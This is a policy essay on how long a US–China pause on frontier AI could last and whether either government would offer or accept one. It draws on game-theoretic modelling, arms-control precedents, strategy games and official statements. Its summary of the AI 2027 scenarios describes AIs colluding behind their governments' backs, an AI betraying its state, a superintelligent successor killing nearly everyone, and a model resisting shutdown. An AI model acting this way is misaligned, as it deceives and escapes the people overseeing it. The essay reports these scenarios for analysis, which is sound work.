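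| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Value of the deal after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each government would do better by racing than by paying for inspectors. An outside observer might see no warning, because the gap between the two countries' best models would be the same as on the first day.

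Cheaper monitoring would make the deal much more durable. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal could survive a window of 3.45 months and would remain worth keeping through month 31.8. The game stops applying after that, because a cheat could no longer catch up before the three-year pause in Gan's example is due to end. If monitoring cost twice as much, the governments would never sign. How long the deal lasts also depends on how quickly the leader could restart its program. If restarting took one month, the deal would last until month 14.8, and if it took two, until month 10.9. If compute doubled every three months, the deal would also end earlier, at month 10.9.

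The governments could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause and let inspectors check. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. If the 10% risk in the game falls in proportion, to 6.8%, the deal is worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Each side then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring, and the deal lasts until month 25.5. Checking the research would make monitoring more expensive, but the deal would still last longer than before if the cost rose by less than 27%.

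The more alike the rivals are, the less time they have for an agreement. If the follower got 41% of its initial progress from diffusion instead of 81%, and made up the difference with its own research, the deal would last two and a half months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and copied nothing, but still started six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so the two governments could not reach a deal without cheaper monitoring.

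### What the dates rest on

Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and calls the last workable month a "conditional boundary" rather than an estimate of how long a treaty would last. Other reasonable inputs change that month a lot. In the game, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but the scenario behind the model implies 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to answer a breakout would not be believable. As safety research makes a race less deadly, the deal becomes workable at month 6.1 and remains so until month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28% risk, a race is less frightening, so the deal is hardly worth accepting and lasts only a few days.

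The model also assumes that being briefly overtaken is decisive. If the follower cheated from the first day while the leader waited out the full three years, the follower would pass the leader's frozen AI. But the leader would still be the first to build AI better than human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Cheating helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before then, for example to sabotage the leader's data centers. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, the follower has no reason to cheat, though the leader still might.

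Gan's standard for deterrence is also low. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but at the minimum level of monitoring a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring the two governments would pay for, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. Reducing that to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring. A leader who could not accept a 50% chance of defeat would not sign the agreement.

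The benefit of a pause also depends on whether the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. If it does, a two-year joint pause in Gan's simulation reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country's project continues to the end and remains dangerous, the risk is 79%.

The claim that growing compute shortens the response window is more robust than any of the dates, because it holds in every variation that has a window.

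### Would Plan A's pause outlast the clock?

Plan A would hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. That is 60 months, more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. The comparison is loose because some differences between the two pauses would make Plan A's easier to sustain, while others would make it harder.

Gan describes a cheater that secretly uses its country's whole AI program. Under Plan A, a secret project would have only its hidden chips and might need many years. A government that seized its declared data centers could use all of them, but its rival would probably notice immediately. The outcome would then depend on how fast the rival could respond, which is why Plan A includes a threat to destroy new data centers.

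Compute would also grow more slowly during Plan A's pause than in Gan's model. A hundredfold rise between 2033 and 2040 means a doubling about every 13 months, compared with every six in the model. Gan finds that slowing the doubling time from three months to six extends the deal from 10.9 to 18.9 months. If slowing it again to about a year had the same proportional effect, the deal would last around 33 months, still well short of five years.

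On the other hand, Plan A would pause development at a much more dangerous point. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A's begins when AI already matches top experts and the next step is superintelligence. A short lead would be worth more at that stage. Plan A also lets Chinese companies catch up, which in Gan's model makes a deal shorter. One of the plan's defenders at the AI Futures Project conceded that catching up would give China less reason to want a deal, though it might give the United States more.

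"Deal Decline", a supplement by the AI Futures Project, estimates how likely the project's own deal is to break down. Friedman reports a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.3% annually, and a deal would have a 72% chance of lasting five years without either and a 14% chance of lasting thirty. MIRI's halt might have to last for decades, so at this rate it would probably fail too soon.

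The risk rises over time in Gan's model, but the AI Futures Project expects it to fall once lie detectors work well and AI systems can help enforce the rules. In a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, an online review, agreements become "more stable than ever, because it's so hard to cheat". Both forecasts concern secret cheating, but governments have usually ended arms agreements openly.

### What ended or sustained earlier agreements

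| Agreement | In force | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 1994–2009 | After 15 years, unless extended | Expired, and New START replaced it 14 months later |
| New START | 2011–2026 | After 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Extended once, then expired without a successor |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | Main limits to lapse after 10 to 15 years | The United States left after 28 months |
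| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | None | No party has withdrawn, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | None | No party has withdrawn |

START and New START are the closest precedents for an AI deal in form. Two rivals accepted equal limits on equipment that inspectors could count. Each also kept enough missiles on submarines to retaliate whatever the other did, so a few hidden warheads would not have changed the balance. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The possible breach caused no crisis. Either country would have had years to respond to serious cheating, whereas a country in an AI pause might have months.

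Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the main obstacles to an extension were Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal, which the treaty did not cover. Russia offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year without verification. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, before Washington had responded. That day, Trump called for a new treaty instead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations.

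An AI deal between the United States and China could fail in the same way, over a crisis in Taiwan or progress in a country that had not signed. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses had no end date and lasted 30 years, until President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002, partly because of countries outside the treaty. Finke quotes Bush as saying that it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks".

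The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the best precedent for managing a response window, the time other governments have to react if one breaks an agreement. Before the deal, American officials thought Iran could make enough enriched uranium for a bomb in two or three months. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, which raised the estimate to about a year. An AI pause that let chips accumulate would shorten the window, because a government that broke the agreement would have more chips to use.

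The Iran nuclear deal failed after Trump, who had not negotiated it and considered it a bad deal, withdrew in 2018. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, but the Senate had never ratified the deal. It limited only Iran's program, so it was more like an offer of benefits in return for restraint than a mutual pause. Perry World House notes that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its program had not succeeded by late 2026.

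The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted for more than fifty years because it has no inspectors and almost nothing else tests whether its members comply. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons it had renounced, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The United States had given up its own program before the convention existed and did not plan to rebuild it, so Soviet cheating did not draw it back into a race. A ban on AI research without good monitoring might survive on paper in the same way, but a government that discovered cheating would have much more reason to break the ban too.

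The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful of these agreements and the least like an AI deal. Its members first signed a looser convention in 1985, mainly promising research, and agreed on binding limits two years later. Chemical companies found substitutes, members restricted trade with outsiders, and a fund helped poorer countries with the costs. A member that cheated could make money but not gain power over the others. In 2018, scientists found that someone was still making a banned chemical. They used air samples to trace much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. A pause on frontier AI might also last if there were cheap substitutes that were nearly as useful.

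### Terms that could make a deal last longer

Stopping the growth of compute would be the most direct way to keep Gan's estimate of the catch-up time from shrinking. If neither country's computing capacity grew, even during a breakout, the follower would need more than 13 months to catch up, however late in the pause it cheated. MIRI's draft treaty would allow a cap on chip production, and Davidson's alternative to Plan A would also hold chips steady. But the governments would lose much of the economic growth expected under Plan A, and the catch-up time would still shrink if algorithms kept improving.

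If compute does grow, inspectors have to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on. A one-year deadline for detection would be short enough at the start. But if the follower breaks out a year into the pause and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline and the follower has already caught up. Gan suggests tightening the deadline over time or restarting earlier. Slower diffusion would also help. Halving the rate of diffusion would extend the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would extend it only to 13.3. Publishing frontier research, as Plan A recommends, would probably speed up diffusion.

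None of the eight agreements and treaty systems that Finke compares includes a test for whether its purpose has been achieved, but an AI pause needs one if development is ever to resume safely. Finke recommends limiting the size of training runs for five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the deal by two years or let it end.

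This would give researchers time to work out what counts as safe, but the governments might still be arguing about the answer more than three years after the date in Gan's main example. A fixed end date makes a breakout less tempting just before the scheduled restart, because a cheater has no time to get ahead. But Finke warns that if companies expect the deal to lapse, they will spend its last months preparing to race.

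Finke would let a government leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. MIRI's draft requires twelve months. A short notice period gives a government less reason to cheat, because it can soon leave legally. If it obeys the limits until the notice expires, its rival has time to prepare and neither gets a head start. Finke includes this exit mainly because a country outside the deal might catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed. Bringing more countries into the agreement would therefore remove one of the best reasons to leave.

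Such terms do not protect a deal from a new president who dislikes it. Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations and reversible concessions, and passing domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership. Ratification alone might not be enough, since Bush withdrew from a treaty the Senate had approved. A law limiting training runs would be harder to discard, because Congress would have to repeal it. China's leaders face no comparable check, so such laws would reassure Beijing more than Washington.

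## How would the two governments respond to an offer?

These terms matter only if one government offers a deal and the other accepts it, so every proposal depends on a guess about how leaders would behave. The AI Futures Project has given its guesses in unusual detail, in two scenarios where the United States and China sign a treaty.

### The deals in *AI 2027* and Plan A

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a race to superintelligence would go in *AI 2027*, and wrote two endings. In both, the governments sign a treaty only after each country has built AI far more capable than people. In the "race" ending, neither country really controls its AI. The two AIs make a private deal, then persuade their governments to sign a treaty in 2029 that replaces both AIs with a jointly designed successor. The leaders think they are ending an arms race, but the successor kills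 nearly everyone the following year.

In the "slowdown" ending, an American company discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. The company shuts the model down and builds safer ones, and the two countries sign a treaty in July 2028. But China's AI has secretly betrayed its government in return for resources in space. When protests break out in 2030, the AI sabotages the Communist Party's efforts to suppress them, and the Party falls.

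AIs do most of the bargaining in both endings, so neither is much use as evidence about a negotiated slowdown. The endings do reflect an expectation in 2025 that the two governments would not agree on limits before superintelligence arrived. A Chinese official could read the second ending as a good reason to turn down an American offer.

Plan A sets the deal in the last year or so before superintelligence. It assumes a wise American government, while Chinese leaders have to act in their own interest. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors think China would accept because its leaders would share American fears that AI was moving too fast, disrupting society and perhaps endangering everyone. Chinese leaders would also be losing, so they would prefer a tie that both sides could enforce.

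The authors do not think such a deal is likely. Friedman reports that individual authors put the chance of Plan A at 3% to 15%, and of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. According to Timewell, they put the chance of a full-speed race at 25% to 50%.

It helps to break such a number into steps. Washington must make an offer, Beijing must accept it in principle, and negotiators must finish in time:

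chance of a deal = chance of an offer × chance of acceptance × chance of finishing in time

If all three steps are equally likely, each must have about a 46% chance for the combined chance to reach 10%. Someone who agreed about the other two steps but gave Chinese acceptance only a 15% chance would get about 3%, the bottom of the authors' range. Much of the disagreement about Plan A could therefore come from different views of how likely China is to accept.

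### Would China settle for a tie?

The claim that China would accept because it was losing depends on three conditions, and the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* treats all of them as uncertain. The American lead, which the critique puts at about eight months, has to last or grow. AI progress has to be so fast that a lead of this size brings general dominance. Chinese leaders also have to see this coming. If each condition had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, all three would hold only 22% of the time. The critique also notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, drones, industrial robots and much else. Chinese leaders may find it hard to believe that a few months' delay in software could undo those advantages.

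Other critics think China would demand parity first. One, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, expects Beijing to accept equality with the United States in AI but never a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another says the United States will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, the essay concludes, the two governments probably could not agree on any terms, even with a very wise American president, unless Washington got much else in return or times became desperate.

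The history of nuclear arms control gives this objection some support. In 2020 the United States pressed China to join its arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, who then ran arms control at China's foreign ministry, answered that China would be happy to join the next day if the United States cut its arsenal, which was more than ten times as large, to China's level. China stayed out and has since expanded its arsenal quickly. In 1996, by contrast, about two months after its last nuclear test, it signed a treaty that banned all such tests for every member. Beijing seems readier to sign when the rule is equal and it already has most of what it needs.

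Plan A would give China parity of one kind. Both countries would work under the same capability ceiling, and Chinese companies could catch up with American ones. But two countries with equally good models can still grow at different speeds. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year beside a Chinese one growing 100%. If they start out equal, then after ten years the ratio between them is:

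(2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9

A tie in AI would then have given the United States a ninefold advantage in everything else. The scenario deals with this by limiting growth and adjusting each country's share of robots, so the negotiators would have to agree on the future size of both economies as well as the rules for AI. If both economies instead grew at the same capped rate, any gap at the signing would remain.

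Plan A suggests that the Communist Party does not yet appreciate how much superintelligence matters and will change its policy when it does. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics and doubts it, because Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI inside a consortium that exposes their research and restricts their army. Consistent with this view, Beijing discouraged Nvidia purchases, giving up computing power that Chinese companies badly wanted so that China could become self-sufficient sooner.

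A government with these priorities might object less to a limit on AI than to foreign inspectors. If so, Beijing would be more likely to accept a simpler deal, which satellites and a few visits could check, than Plan A's detailed monitoring. Larsen says the plan's team knows much more about AI than about its politics. He asks for research on how the Party would view such a deal and on versions that would be easier to accept, such as one with less openness about research.

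### Would Washington make the offer?

Plan A needs an American president who sees AI and China as a single problem. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that this would happen by 2028. The reader argued that most politicians see them as two separate issues and find the idea of superintelligence absurd. The reader added that China, though plainly the most important foreign policy challenge, does not seem to shape what Washington does from month to month.

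People who take superintelligence seriously may also see no point in an offer. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that supporters of racing commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did, and conclude that Washington should race too instead of trying diplomacy. Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause is one example. This belief is hard to correct because a government that is sure of a refusal never makes the offer that could prove it wrong. A private offer would be a fairly low-risk way to test it. The main risk is that Beijing might drag out the talks while its companies caught up, which Washington could limit by setting a deadline and not slowing AI development until both sides had signed.

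Kokotajlo gives American leaders a selfish reason to want a deal. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, he says nuclear weapons almost never threaten the country that owns them and are of little use in domestic politics. But superintelligence might turn on its owner, or help a president end American democracy. This argument would appeal more to Congress and voters than to a president who expected to control the superintelligence.

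The review *Plan A by AI 2040* finds the case against a deal no stronger than the case against limiting nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, and judges that the Baruch Plan of 1946 "wasn't hopelessly far from working". Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the plan is less encouraging. Either way, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on any nuclear limit until 1963, and an AI deal that took 17 years would probably come too late.

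Political limits can also shift quickly. The essay on reactions to Plan A points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic governments imposed long lockdowns and paid out trillions of dollars, which nobody would have believed a few months earlier. It makes the same point about the White House's response to Anthropic's Mythos model. The AI Futures Project itself may have underestimated how quickly these limits can shift. Its account of its strategy games called major government intervention unlikely before an AI could automate research engineering, but by June 2026 an American export order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

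### What players do in strategy games

Researchers have tried to learn how leaders would behave by having people play them. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the largest published body of such experience, 43 sessions over four years of a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising. Teams play the United States, China, and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. According to the people who ran the sessions, races made the simulated world less stable, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Agreements between countries came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically.

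The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times. Each game has 8 to 14 players and lasts about four hours. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. At the start, an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China is running a stolen copy. Cyberattacks happen in every game. Players sometimes invade Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war. Most games end with superintelligence, so any agreements the players reach seldom prevent it.

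One participant had played a version of the game similar to Plan A, in which an unusually worried and competent American government led an international pause. According to an account of another game, one player thought the Chinese team had been too timid and might have done better by pushing hard for a deal early on. If real Chinese leaders reasoned this way, Beijing could make the first offer.

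RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that began with news of a Chinese AI "moonshot" and an American company's request for government help. The players concentrated on checking the technical claims and building the government's own expertise, and they often recommended investment too. Real officials would probably start the same way, and they might spend months judging the claims before considering an offer to China.

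These games are good at exposing gaps in a plan. Players may discover that nobody has the authority to stop a company, or that a theft has made a promise worthless. They can also change the minds of people in power. In 1983 the American secretary of defense took part in a Pentagon exercise, Proud Prophet, that ended in an enormous nuclear war. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, officials then dropped some of their more aggressive ideas.

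Games cannot give the probability of a deal. Even if none of 30 games had produced a lasting agreement, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%, which is close to the authors' odds for Plan A. More games would reduce this uncertainty, but the larger problem is that the players differ from real leaders. An American researcher playing Xi has no Politburo to persuade and loses nothing by being wrong. People who sign up for a game about superintelligence already believe it might arrive soon, and critics doubt that real leaders will believe this in time. The results also depend on the designers, who decide how each technology works. A game that begins with stolen weights is likely to produce less trust than one that begins with working inspections.

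Games with serving officials from both countries would be more informative, especially if Chinese and American players sometimes swapped sides. Organizers could also vary one condition at a time, such as the size of the American lead, and count how often players made a deal.

### What Beijing has said and done

Chinese official language on AI became much stronger in November 2026. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up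 AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Xi made similar remarks in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control.

The Qiushi essay is some evidence for the awakening that Plan A predicts. Party officials read the journal for guidance on what they may say and think, so an essay there makes it safer for others to raise the subject. But a slowdown would hurt the leading country more than one that is behind, so Beijing would have reason to publish the essay even if it merely wanted the United States to slow down and did not fear superintelligence.

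China's actions are harder to interpret. The government makes developers register and test their models, which takes time and money. Those rules show that Beijing is willing to regulate its companies, but not whether it would stop them from building models more powerful than an American rival's.

Friedman doubts that China is suited to independent audits. Its record on inspections is mixed. Since joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, China has admitted international inspectors hundreds of times, including to commercial plants. But those inspectors work for an international organization, follow rules that apply to every member, and look for weapons that China had already renounced. Plan A's auditors would include Americans and would examine one of China's most valued industries. The convention also allows members to demand a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site, but no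 country has ever demanded one, so nobody knows whether China would allow it.

### What Washington has said and done

Trump's statements on AI were mixed during the autumn. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

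A verified joint limit would meet the condition attached to guardrails, because a rule that both countries had to obey would not put the United States behind. It is hard to tell whether Trump had anything like this in mind. His statement of November 19 suggests he did not, and he made it to an audience of foreign governments that might have wanted a say in American policy.

Voters would probably give a president room to act. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. Neither poll shows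 that Americans would accept Chinese inspectors in Texas or give up a lead over China. People may also hold these opinions without basing their votes on them.

In practice, Washington has restricted who may use some American models, which cost an American company money, and has tightened controls on the chips China can rent, which risked Chinese retaliation. Neither policy limits what American companies may build. The longest delay in frontier development that November was Anthropic's own decision.

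### Would a serious accident help?

Many supporters of a deal expect an accident to change leaders' minds. In Plan A, a series of alarming models convinces the American government that events are out of its control. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when people turn to whatever plan is ready.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of this. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, then largely resumed it. Two months later Trump was still calling the danger a hoax, though within a week of that remark Bessent proposed the alert system to China. The accident may have helped to give the two governments a way to talk about accidents, but it did not lead to a limit on the work that caused it.

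Larger disasters have had similar results. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments agreed within five months on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents, but not on building fewer reactors. The Soviet Union signed the convention at once. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to the hotline and the partial test ban within a year, but the Soviet Union also concluded that it needed many more missiles. During the pandemic, the American and Chinese governments took extraordinary powers at home while each accused the other of causing or hiding the outbreak.

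After an AI accident, much would depend on whom people blamed. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, many Americans would see it as an attack. If an American model did, Washington might well restrain its own companies, and Beijing might see a chance to catch up. An accident that hurt both countries, with evidence that both could examine, would make the best case for a joint limit. Even then, if the model had broken into thousands of networks, every army would have seen what it could do and might want one like it.

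Suppose that, in the three-step estimate, an accident raises the chance of an American offer from 46% to 70% but lowers the chance of Chinese acceptance from 46% to 30%, because China hopes to gain from American hesitation. The chance of a deal would still be about 10%, so an accident helps only if it frightens both governments at roughly the same time.

The accident must also leave people able to respond. *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending depends on a company catching Agent-4 and switching it off. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario, Agent-4 does not "go down without a fight", which AI Futures Project considers plausible for a model that capable. The accidents that governments survive may be too mild to persuade them.

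### Acts that would show intent

A statement is weak evidence of intent if a government would make it whether or not it was sincere. An observer's new odds that the government is sincere equal the old odds × *r*, where *r* is how many times likelier a sincere government is to take the action than a bluffing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing sincerely wants a limit. If 90% of sincere governments and 75% of bluffing ones would publish a warning about superintelligence, reading one raises the official's estimate only to 23%. If 40% of sincere governments but only 5% of bluffing ones would open a large data center to American engineers, seeing Beijing do so raises it from 20% to 67%.

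The most informative acts are those that would hurt a government that was only pretending:

| Who acts | What it could do | Why a bluffing government would avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pass a law limiting its own companies' frontier training | Its lead would shrink if China did nothing |
| United States | Offer in writing to relax named chip controls in return for limits | China might accept |
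| China | Declare its largest AI data centers and the origin of their chips | The list would expose smuggled chips and could help a rival choose targets |
| China | Let American engineers test monitoring equipment at a working data center | They might learn how to catch real cheating |
| Either | Send officials with authority over security and AI programs to the dialogue | They could commit the government to something |

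Some of these acts would be risky even for a sincere government, so failing to take them is weak evidence of insincerity. China might withhold a list of data centers because it feared sabotage, which American strategists have openly discussed. The two governments could reduce the risk by starting with one new commercial site that held no military work.

Kokotajlo's revised advice is to regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules, which would begin with the first row of the table. Regulating first would give Beijing better evidence of American intent than any speech. If China then tightened its own rules within a few months, the claim that it would race regardless would be much weaker. If it sped up instead, Washington could lift the limits, but it would have lost some of its lead.
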